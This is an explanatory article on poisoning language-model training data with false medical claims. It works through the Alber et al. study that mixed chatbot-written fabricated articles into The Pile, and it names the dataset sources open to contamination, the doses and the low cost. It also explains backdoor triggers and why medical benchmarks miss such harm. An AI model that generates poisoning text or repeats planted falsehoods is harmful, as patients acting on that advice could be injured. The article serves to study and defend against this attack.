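# False medical claims in the training data of language models

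## How medical claims on the web become part of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. Developers train them on a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web, which includes research papers and hospital leaflets as well as forum posts and advertisements for quack cures. Anyone who can publish a web page can add to this training data. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. The medical version drew wide attention in January 2025, when Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a model whose training data included a small amount of fabricated medical text gave more harmful answers but still scored normally on standard medical tests.

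### From text to probabilities

Before training begins, software splits the text into tokens, the units that a model processes and predicts. A token is on average somewhat shorter than a word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which one model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. Long drug names are often also split into several tokens.

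The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then looks at the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes a little more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula. Training minimises the sum, over all tokens in the text, of

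−log P(token | all the tokens before it)

The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the actual next token, whether or not the text is true. It is close to zero when that probability is high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and related methods. These later stages can remove some of what the model learned from bad text. Kalai and colleagues credit them with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which some effects of poisoning remained after these stages.

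### Two claims competing for one sentence

Take an invented illness, Halden fever, which antibiotics cure and fasting makes worse. Suppose that 100 web pages contain the sentence "Doctors treat Halden fever with ...", and that 90 of them end it with "antibiotics" and 10 with "fasting". For simplicity, let each ending be one token. If the model assigns probability p to "antibiotics" and 1 − p to "fasting", its average penalty over the 100 pages is

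−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest (0.33) when p = 0.9, the proportion in the pages. It rises to 0.47 if the model puts 99 percent on the correct ending, so pretraining pushes the model toward the proportions in the text, including the errors. If the chatbot then picks its words at random according to these probabilities, about one answer in ten recommends fasting.

If someone then publishes 100 more pages that end in "fasting", the count becomes 90 against 110, the best value of p drops to 0.45, and the false ending becomes more likely than the correct one. In a training set of a billion pages, the new pages are only one in ten million, but almost none of the other pages mention Halden fever, so they do little to offset the false claim. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) states more generally that false continuations can overtake correct ones, especially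 when the correct fact is rare or when different texts express it inconsistently.

Researchers usually report the size of an attack as the poisoned share, the fraction of all training tokens that comes from planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether planted text can make a model favor one of two rival companies (Pfizer over Moderna, for instance), using poisoned shares of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent. Even the smallest share would be ten million tokens in a training set of a trillion. As the Halden example suggests, these figures need careful reading because a share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to the balance of claims on one subject.

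Experiments support the main point, although real models do not count pages this neatly. Tian and Rizoiu gave eight models further training on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, two of the smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000 per country, all eight models preferred the false one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. The false claim carried over only partly to other uses. When a fixed program tried to identify the capital from a model's yes-or-no answers in a guessing game, it chose the false city in 2.7 to 21.3 percent of rounds.

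*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether small language models favor true claims over equally common false ones, using mathematical text in which each problem appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers were random, the largest model in the main comparison put 59 percent of the probability on the right answer. When the wrong answers all followed one consistent false rule, the right answer got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and most of the shortfall from an even split came from the false answers being slightly shorter. The right answer was favored over answers from one other false rule, for reasons Krestnikov could not establish. Mathematics is very different from medicine, but a poisoner who repeats the same false claim in every document is producing the consistent kind of error.

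Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked inside models for signs of competition between conflicting facts. They wrote biographies of fictional people, gave half of the people a second biography with a different university or employer, and trained models on the result. In one model, GPT-2 XL, predictions grew steadily more certain through most of the layers, whether or not the facts conflicted. When the facts did conflict, predictions became less certain again only in the last few layers, as probability moved to the rival answer. The paper also cites earlier work in which models favoured formal, well-spelled text, so they may also favour a fabricated medical claim that looks like a journal article.

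Repetition probably also matters because the gain from training on a claim fades as training moves on to other text, and repeating the claim renews it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measured this fading for facts. The gain declines with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in steps removes about the same amount.

### Where a false answer comes from

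If a chatbot tells a user to fast through Halden fever, someone may have poisoned its training data. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how adversaries publish false claims on websites and models absorb those claims during training, so poisoning the data doesn't require a break-in.

The claim may also be ordinary misinformation, written without language models in mind by people who believed it or had something to sell. Training does not distinguish such claims from those planted to mislead a model. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which alleged more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on these posts, the models produced claims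 of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some cases are neither malicious nor accidental, such as an eye disease that researchers invented and chatbots later described as real.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a chatbot with a backdoor might recommend antibiotics to nearly everyone and fasting only to users whose question included an odd string of characters. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor. Most poisoning research has studied backdoors, according to Tian and Rizoiu, but a patient who asks an ordinary question is at greater risk from falsehoods that need no trigger.

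The last possibility is that no page recommended fasting and the model made the advice up, which is called hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that such errors would arise even from flawless training data. Their argument starts from the fact that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. An arbitrary fact such as a birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn, so 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get wrong the facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday, so repetition protects against hallucination, though poisoners also exploit it.

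Many authors use the word "hallucination" more loosely. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content from a model as a medical hallucination, which would include answers that result from poisoned training data. In one of their examples, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease, for whom amoxicillin is the safe choice. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the model learned the error from a text or made it up. Kim, Jeong and colleagues add that such errors tend to be phrased in correct clinical language, which makes them hard for people without medical training to spot.

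All of these errors are stored in the model's parameters. A falsehood can also enter an answer through retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. In November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites, and Tian and Rizoiu class that incident as a failure in choosing sources. Blocking a bad page stops the system from retrieving it again, but a model that has already trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. Retrieval does not dependably correct for bad training either. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a system that draws on many sources may still fail to put reliable medical evidence first.

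### Benchmarks and knowledge graphs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to score and compare models. Kim and colleagues list MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA among the usual medical benchmarks. The score on a multiple-choice benchmark is the percentage of the model's choices that match the answer key; with four options, blind guessing earns 25 percent. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular general benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *RELIANCE* (2026) describes MedQA and the broader MMLU as tests of standardised exam questions and narrow clinical settings, in contrast to newer sets such as HealthBench, which consists of conversations. To measure danger rather than accuracy, reviewers read the model's free text and count harmful completions, which are continuations of a medical prompt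 that could injure a patient who believed them.

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triplets of a concept, a relation and a second concept, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Standard vocabularies such as SNOMED CT give "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same entry. An editor can find a single triplet and correct or delete it, which is harder with a fact spread across a model's parameters. A program could turn the chatbot's advice into "fasting, may treat, Halden fever" and look for that triplet in the graph. If it is missing, the claim may be false or the graph may be incomplete.

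Three numbers describe how well any such screening works. As an example, a screener might check 1,000 passages, 100 of them harmful, and flag 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful passages it flags, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of harmless passages it does not flag, is 95 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are harmful, is 90 out of 135, or 67 percent. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful passages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages were harmful, the same screener would flag 9 of them along with about 50 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 15 percent.

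### Chatbots as a source of health advice

Many people now ask chatbots medical questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, based on a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026. A quarter use them to try to find the cause of symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts overall use at 32 percent over the past year. A late 2025 survey published by West Health and Gallup (West Health, 2026) puts it at one in four, or more than 66 million people.

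In the KFF poll, 42 percent of users who had asked about physical health and 58 percent of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional. Only 5 percent of the health users in the Pew survey called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful, but people who need to ask a health question may not be able to reliably judge the accuracy of the answer.

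When a drug injures someone, a report can enter a public record, and enough reports can reveal a pattern. DeVerna and colleagues argue that harm from chatbots leaves no comparable record, because only the company that runs the model can see the conversation, and a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with that exchange. They describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they never recovered the conversation.

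Even a full transcript would not have shown where the advice came from. To trace a harmful answer back to a false text, researchers have to add the text to the training data themselves and compare the resulting model with one trained without it.

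## Planting false medical articles in a public training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of text. The New York University team trained one model on the ordinary text and the others on versions in which they had replaced a small part with false medical articles. They then compared what the models wrote about medicine. They did not put any of the false articles on the web, so the experiment shows what such text does once it is in the training data, but not how easily it gets there.

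### The Pile

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open datasets and language models, compiled The Pile from 22 sources. *The Pile* (2021) gives the dataset's size as 825 GiB of English text, or about 886 billion bytes. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 18.1 percent of what a model reads in one full pass through the dataset. Full biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 14.4 percent, and summaries from PubMed Abstracts make up 3.1 percent. EleutherAI gave both PubMed collections extra weight by including them twice in each pass, so a model trained on The Pile reads almost as much biomedical literature as Common Crawl text.

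Nobody has read the whole Pile, and Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, call it impractical to check that every text is what it purports to be. Alber and colleagues asked which of its 22 parts an outsider could contaminate if someone assembled the same collection again today. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* labels a part "stable" if people check what goes in, for example through peer review or government vetting, and "vulnerable" otherwise. Fifteen parts are stable. The seven vulnerable ones are Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, two collections of subtitles, and a second web crawl whose only quality filter was Reddit votes.

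Some of these labels are debatable. Wikipedia counts as stable because its editors police one another, but according to the supplement, vandalism of obscure articles may go unnoticed and an edit timed to coincide with a bulk download could escape their notice. Books3, which came from a file-sharing site for books, counts as stable because users voted on uploads and most members needed an invitation. A stable source can also contain errors. Nobody can now tamper with Project Gutenberg's books, but they all date from before 1919 and may contain obsolete medicine. According to TechSpot, PubMed also still holds papers on treatments that better evidence has displaced.

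Most of The Pile's medical content is in the two PubMed collections. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report that about 27.4 percent comes from unmoderated web sources. An attacker might be able to add false articles to this part, though most of it may be accurate.

The Pile is old by the standards of the field. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection, released by a group that includes EleutherAI researchers. It contains eight terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text, about nine times as much as the Pile.

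### Sixty concepts and 150,000 articles

Alber and colleagues chose 20 medical concepts in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the 60 concepts are mentioned over 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5 percent of its documents. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. There is therefore much less genuine text to offset a false article about an obscure drug than one about stroke.

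The team attacked only some of the concepts and kept the rest as controls. The supplement reports 50,000 false articles per field, at 5,000 per concept, which implies that each field had ten attacked concepts and ten controls. Three such sets make 150,000 articles, and Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that the team produced that many within 24 hours. A commercial chatbot wrote them for less than $100 per 50,000. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the neurosurgeon and co-author Eric Oermann works, one fabricated study concerned the safety of craniotomy (surgically opening the skull) without anaesthesia.

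### Training the models

The models follow the general design of OpenAI's GPT-3 but are much smaller. The main ones have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained for 30,000 steps. Each step used 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 1.05 million tokens, for a total of 31.4 billion. Later models with 4 billion parameters were trained for 100,000 steps on 104.7 billion tokens. Both totals exceed a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 26 billion for the smaller models and 80 billion for the larger ones.

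To poison a model, the team changed the program that feeds text to the processors. At random intervals, the program replaced a batch of text from The Pile with false articles, often enough for them to make up 0.5 or 1 percent of all training tokens. At 1 percent, an average training step included about 10,500 false tokens, or 17 articles. The team did this to imitate what would happen if someone corrupted that percentage of the dataset and then shuffled it. The supplement lists one baseline model and six poisoned ones, probably one for each combination of three fields and two percentages.

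The false articles average 600 tokens, so a set of 50,000 contains 30 million tokens. One percent of the 31.4 billion training tokens is 314 million, so at that share the model must have been trained on each false article about ten times, and at 0.5 percent about five times. This repetition probably made the attack stronger.

TechSpot mistakenly reported that the team replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of "the relevant information" on a topic. The supplement gives these percentages as shares of all the training text, and only a small part of that text concerns the chosen concepts, so the error makes the attack sound far milder than it was.

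By a rough estimate, the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained at a 1 percent share probably read more false text than genuine text about a typical targeted concept. At four bytes per token, The Pile contains between 220 and 340 billion tokens, depending on whether one counts repeated parts once or every time. The models therefore read between a tenth and a seventh of it. Fourteen million mentions of 60 concepts come to about 230,000 per concept, so a model would have read some 220,000 to 330,000 mentions of ten average concepts. At a 1 percent share, the same model read false articles about its ten targeted concepts more than 500,000 times. Many of the genuine mentions were presumably in passing, while each false article was entirely about its concept. The higher doses are therefore closer to the Halden fever case in which 110 pages recommend fasting and 90 recommend antibiotics than to a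 case with one bad page in a hundred.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) controls this balance directly. Its researchers continued training existing models on text made up solely of statements about selected facts, with a fixed share of them false, such as 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent. This gives an exact ratio of false to true statements, but the models read no ordinary text in between. Alber and colleagues' procedure is much closer to how developers pretrain a model, but the ratio for each concept has to be estimated, like the one above.

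The team next looked for the smallest amount of false text that would do measurable harm. They used false articles about vaccines, a subject outside the original three fields, and reduced the articles' share of the training data step by step. The table below compares the amounts, with token counts calculated from the training set-up.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | False tokens read | False tokens in an average batch |
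|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million | 10,500 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.4 billion | 0.5% | 157 million | 5,200 |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.1% | 105 million | 1,050 |
| 4 billion | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1.05 million | 10 |

At the lowest dose, the model read the equivalent of one false article every 57 steps. A million tokens is about 1,750 articles of 600 tokens. The paper, as quoted by Tangermann, gives a figure of 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, which the team generated for $5. With so few tokens, there was no room to repeat articles, so the model would have read each one about once. Any effect must then come from many different articles that change the model in the same way.

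The false articles were probably also a small minority of the text about vaccines in this model's training data. If vaccines come up as often as the average concept among the 60, that data included between 70,000 and 110,000 genuine mentions alongside the 2,000 false articles. This makes the result at the lowest dose the most surprising part of the experiment and the part that most needs checking.

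NYU Langone's own account of the work also wrongly says that the team injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The team poisoned only small models, which it had trained for the purpose. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, appears only in an estimate of what a larger attack would cost.

### Prompting the models and judging the answers

Because the trained models were base models, the team gave them the beginnings of sentences to complete. For the three original fields, each opening was the name of a concept followed by "is", "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". A program replaced the names with random synonyms from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a US government resource that links different names for the same medical concept. For example, "high blood pressure treatment" might become "hypertension treatment". This made the results less likely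 to depend on one wording.

Each continuation had to be at least 30 tokens long. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model choose its more likely words even more often than it would at a temperature of 1. This tends to hide rare errors. If a model gives "antibiotics" a probability of 90 percent and "fasting" 10 percent, sampling at 0.7 reduces the share of answers that recommend fasting to about 4 percent. A few hundred continuations may therefore not show everything a model has learned from false text.

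The vaccine experiments used ten openings, and half of them prompt the model to list harms: "risks", "risks for", "side effects of", "dangers" and "may cause". The baseline model received the same openings, so the comparison is fair. But the percentage of harmful continuations is weak evidence of how often a model would mislead someone who asked when to get a flu shot. Artsi and colleagues describe the openings as adversarial, which is too strong. They contain no trigger and no attempt to trick the model, and people type similar phrases into search engines every day.

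Human reviewers then read hundreds of passages and counted the harmful completions. This takes more judgement than scoring an exam, because a passage that exaggerates a common side effect might frighten one patient away from a useful drug and have no effect on another. Annotators can agree much more easily on whether a text makes a specific claim than on whether a paragraph about warfarin is dangerous. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, two annotators only had to decide whether each text asserted arson arrests. They did not know which model had written which text, and they agreed on all 240.

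### More harm, including on untouched subjects

The models trained with 0.5 or 1 percent false text produced more harmful completions about the targeted concepts than the baseline did, but scored about the same on standard medical benchmarks. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted.

If the damage spreads beyond the targeted concepts, false claims about one drug may also make the model less reliable on other treatments. An investigator who tested the model only on the suspected drug would then underestimate the harm.

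There are several possible reasons for the spread. Medical texts overlap, so an article that invents a benefit for one drug will often mention other drugs and diseases. A model may also learn a general pattern from 50,000 articles, such as that texts in the style of a medical paper tend to contradict accepted practice. Or it may learn to write more like the false articles, with more specific and confident recommendations, which gives a weak model more opportunities to say something dangerous. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

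Tian and Rizoiu found a similar spillover in their capital-city guessing game. The model Gemma-2-9B gave answers that led to the right city 26.4 percentage points less often after training on false capitals than after training on true ones. Its answers led to the planted city only 10.3 points more often, so most of the additional errors were cities that the false statements had not promoted. This is partly an effect of the game, because a mix of answers that fit the true capital and answers that fit the false one can point to a third city. Still, the result shows that counting only repetitions of the planted claim can miss much of the damage.

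### What happened at 0.001 percent

Sources report different figures for the smallest amount of misinformation tested. TechSpot writes that "over 7 percent" of the answers contained incorrect information. According to the paper, as quoted by Tangermann, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

The 4.8 percent figure is for the 4-billion-parameter model, since only the larger models were trained on about 100 billion tokens. It is the difference between the poisoned model's rate of harmful answers and a clean model's. TechSpot does not name the model behind its 7 percent figure, which it describes as a share of all answers. That figure may come from a different model, or TechSpot may have mistaken an increase for a total. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 4.8 from 7 and conclude that the rate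 of harmful answers rose from about 2 to 7 percent.

The word "increase" is also ambiguous, but the figure almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points, or about one additional harmful passage in every 21. A relative increase of 4.8 percent would take a model that wrote harmful text in 20 percent of cases to just under 21 percent. To detect so small a change, reviewers would have had to read on the order of 10,000 passages from each model, and they read hundreds. An increase of 4.8 percentage points is a serious failing in a model that patients might consult, but Tangermann's description of a model that "falls apart" greatly overstates it.

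The statistical evidence for this increase is not strong. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a P value of 0.03836. If the poisoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about once in 26 tries. For the later attempts at repair, the supplement describes one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction. If the team also used one here, a two-tailed test would give a P value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team also tried several doses, and each additional comparison is another opportunity for a borderline result.

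However, larger doses also raised the rate of harmful completions, so a small effect at 0.001 percent is plausible. Even smaller doses may not be safe. The supplement describes 0.001 percent as the smallest dose found to increase harm significantly, but whether an increase is significant depends on how many passages people read. With a few hundred passages per model, reviewers would probably miss an increase of one or two percentage points, which could still affect many people if the model had millions of users.

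### What else could explain the difference

Even if the increase is real, it could come from something other than the falsehoods. Unlike the baseline, the poisoned models were trained on both false medical claims and thousands of articles in the style of one particular chatbot. Training a model on the same number of true articles by that chatbot, on the same concepts, would separate the two effects, but the supplement lists only a baseline and six poisoned models.

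Tian and Rizoiu show how much such a control can change the interpretation. They further trained an existing model on false statements about the spleen, and its score on the MMLU benchmark fell by 8.0 percentage points. A second model, trained on the corresponding true statements, lost only 0.2 points less, so nearly all of the decline came from the additional training itself. In a similar pair of models trained on statements about capital cities, the one trained on false statements lost 4.4 points, only 0.3 more than the one trained on true statements.

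That problem is probably less severe for Alber and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu further trained finished models on a narrow set of texts, which tends to make a model forget other things. Alber and colleagues mixed the false articles into pretraining from the beginning, and at the lowest dose only one token in 100,000 came from those articles. The rest was the same kind of text used to train the baseline, so the model is unlikely to have forgotten much medicine. The style of the articles may still have had an effect, especially at the 0.5 and 1 percent doses and on the untargeted concepts. Style alone seems unlikely to explain the harm on the targeted concepts, where the articles directly recommended dangerous things.

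Another weakness is that each condition seems to have had only one training run. Two models trained on the same text still differ somewhat, because each starts from different random numbers and may process the text in a different order. A statistical test comparing harmful passages from one poisoned model and one clean model accounts for chance in sampling the passages but not in training the models. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu trained three models on the same false posts with different random seeds. Out of 12 answers from each model, 5, 2 and 8 asserted arson arrests. With variation like that, a difference of 4.8 points between two models could easily be partly due to chance in training. Several training runs at 0.001 percent would do more to show whether the difference is real than more passages from the same two models.

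The choice of corpus also limits the result, as Carew points out. The Pile contains an unusually large amount of biomedical literature, which should provide some protection against false claims because the model also trains on genuine papers. A corpus drawn almost entirely from the web might provide less protection. But it might also contain far more ordinary health pages, most of them accurate, and modern developers filter such pages for quality before training. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

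Finally, the models are small base models, while the chatbots people use are much larger and have been fine-tuned. Even without poisoning, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters is a poor source of medical advice. Alber and colleagues tried a few simple repairs on their poisoned models without significantly reducing harm, but they acknowledge in the supplement that results may differ for models that have learned to follow instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model does resemble Llama 2 in its ratio of training text to size. It was trained on 26 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for the largest version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

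## Why medical exam questions did not reveal the harm

The poisoned models wrote more dangerous text than the clean one but scored about the same on medical exams, probably for four reasons. The exams contain few questions on the poisoned subjects, and choosing a multiple-choice answer is a different task from writing advice. Models this small may also know too little medicine to lose much of it, and the exams may have too few questions to show a small decline. Later experiments suggest that the first two reasons would also apply to much larger models.

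### The seven benchmarks

Alber and colleagues tested their models on five sets of medical questions and two general tests.

| Benchmark | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | Answer questions from medical licensing exams |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Answer questions from medical entrance exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Answer a research question with yes, no or maybe, given the abstract of a paper |
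| MMLU (two medical sets) | 272 and 265 | Answer questions on clinical knowledge and professional medicine |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | Predict the last word of a story passage |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene |

LAMBADA and HellaSwag measure general command of language and common sense. They can show whether the false articles damaged the model as a whole, but they test almost no medical knowledge.

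On the multiple-choice tests, the team counted the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the models wrote no text. Small models often prefer an option because of its position, for example always leaning toward A. To cancel this out, the team also presented each question with its options in every possible order (24 versions for a four-option question), averaged each option's probability over all the versions, and took the highest. This makes the scores more reliable, but they still don't measure anything about subjects the questions leave out.

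### Few questions concern the poisoned subjects

A model poisoned with false claims about ten concepts should lose marks mainly on questions that involve those concepts. Suppose 25 of the 1,273 MedQA questions involve them, and the unpoisoned model answers 27 percent of all questions correctly, slightly better than guessing. It would get about seven of the 25 right. If poisoning turned all seven into wrong answers, the total score would fall by only half a percentage point. A model that scored 80 percent would lose 20 correct answers on the same 25 questions, or 1.6 points.

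The expected effect on the exam score is even smaller in the vaccine experiment, where the lowest dose raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8 percentage points. If 13 MedQA questions are about vaccines and the poisoning makes the same share of those answers wrong, the model loses less than one mark. Reviewers could detect the increase in harmful completions from a few hundred passages because every passage was about vaccines.

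Limited coverage of the targeted subjects probably does not fully explain why exam questions did not reveal the harm. TechSpot reported that the harm also spread to medical subjects the false articles had not targeted, and a general loss of reliability should lower a model's scores throughout an exam.

A benchmark can also include questions about the planted falsehood and still fail to detect it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with nine billion parameters on text that put the spleen on the right side of the body, although it is on the left. The model then preferred the false anatomy in all 12 of their direct checks. Only six of the 14,042 questions in the full MMLU mention the spleen, and two of those are about its location. The model answered both correctly, perhaps because the wording or the other options revealed the answer. One or two exam questions on a subject are a weak test of what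 a model has learned about it.

### Choosing an option and writing advice

In the Halden fever example, the poisoned model gave "fasting" a probability of 55 percent and "antibiotics" 45 percent. An exam question on the treatment might offer antibiotics, steroids, surgery and antiviral drugs. The model would correctly choose antibiotics because fasting is not an option. Exam writers pick wrong options that tempt students, so they have no reason to include a claim that a poisoner has just made up.

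Even if fasting is one of the options, the exam records only the option the model considers most probable. A model that gives antibiotics a 60 percent probability and fasting 40 percent will choose antibiotics every time, and will get the same mark as a model that never recommends fasting. When it writes freely, though, it will recommend fasting in about four answers out of ten.

PubMedQA has another weakness as a test for poisoning. Each question comes with the abstract of a genuine paper, which a patient asking a chatbot about a vaccine would not usually supply. The model can often find the answer in the abstract without relying on what it learned in training.

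Tian and Rizoiu compared the two ways of testing on a Llama-3.1-8B model they had trained on false capitals. The model named the planted city as the capital in 17 written answers, but in 10 of those cases it still gave the true capital the higher probability when the two were compared as options. In this small experiment with 12 countries, ranking options therefore missed many false statements but raised no false alarms, since no model they tested this way wrote the true capital while ranking the false one higher.

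A false fact can also stay hidden until the model has to use it. When asked for the currency of Chile, one poisoned model correctly answered with the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 such questions put to three poisoned models, the models gave the planted city's currency, continent or other attribute 63 times when asked to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. Similarly, a medical model might name the right drug in an exam but make a mistake in a longer answer that first explains the disease.

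### Models with little to lose

If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

If a model guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 27 percent means it knows the answers to just under 3 percent of the questions, or about 34 of the 1,273 in MedQA. If poisoning erased all of that knowledge, the score would fall by only two points.

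Alber and colleagues' small models may well have been in this position. For comparison, *Layer of Truth* reports that an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 52.9 percent on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations that most people find easy. Guessing would give 25 percent. Licensing exams are much harder, and a smaller model with less training would probably do little better than guess.

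The formula assumes that poisoning at worst reduces a model to guessing. A model that has learned a falsehood may instead choose the wrong option because of it, and so do worse than guessing. This would show up clearly in an exam devoted to the poisoned subject, but a general exam has too few questions on that subject.

### How large a drop the tests could detect

Scores also vary by chance, because a different selection of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of a score, which measures this variation, is

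√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 27 percent accuracy on the 1,273 MedQA questions, it is 1.24 percentage points. If the two models' runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 1.76 points. A difference counts as significant at the 95 percent level when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Two models must therefore differ by about 3.4 points on MedQA before anyone can tell them apart.

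This threshold is more than the two points the model would lose without any medical knowledge. At the same accuracy, the threshold is 1.9 points on MedMCQA and about 7.5 points on each of the two MMLU sets. On PubMedQA, it is 6.2 points if the models answer half the questions correctly. Only MedMCQA could detect even a complete loss of medical knowledge, and the drop would barely exceed its threshold.

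The thresholds also somewhat overstate how sensitive the tests are. If the true drop is exactly 3.4 points, the measured drop will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. A drop would have to be about 4.9 points to be detected in four out of five attempts. Detecting a drop of 0.3 points, roughly what a model would lose by getting every one of 13 vaccine questions wrong, would require an exam with about 170,000 questions.

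Researchers can therefore describe scores as similar when there has been a real decline. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.9 percent on MedQA after fine-tuning on clean text about vaccines and 78.9 percent after fine-tuning on poisoned text. By the method above, this difference is just short of statistical significance. On MedMCQA, which is larger, the difference was 3.7 points, nearly four times its standard error.

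Treating the runs as independent is somewhat too cautious, because both models answer the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For two of Tian and Rizoiu's models, pairing reduces the margin of error on MMLU from about 1.1 points to 0.3. But models that mostly guess disagree on many questions by chance, so pairing would probably help much less with the small models that Alber and colleagues trained.

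### Comparing false training with truthful training

Tian and Rizoiu's spleen experiment largely avoids the problems of low initial accuracy and small samples. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, answered 77.4 percent of MMLU's 14,042 questions correctly, so its score had plenty of room to fall. They trained one copy on 1,800 documents with the correct anatomy and another on matching documents with left and right reversed. Both training sets also included the same 1,200 other documents and had the same total number of tokens.

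The copy trained on the falsehood lost 8.0 points, 0.2 more than the copy trained on true text. That difference could easily be chance, because the 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 points in favor of the truthfully trained copy to 0.1 points in favor of the other. Even in anatomy, where the original model got 106 of 135 questions right, the copy trained on true text got 84 and the copy trained on the falsehood got 85.

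A capable model had thoroughly learned a false claim, but a large benchmark and a paired test did not reveal it because the claim was too narrow to affect the total score.

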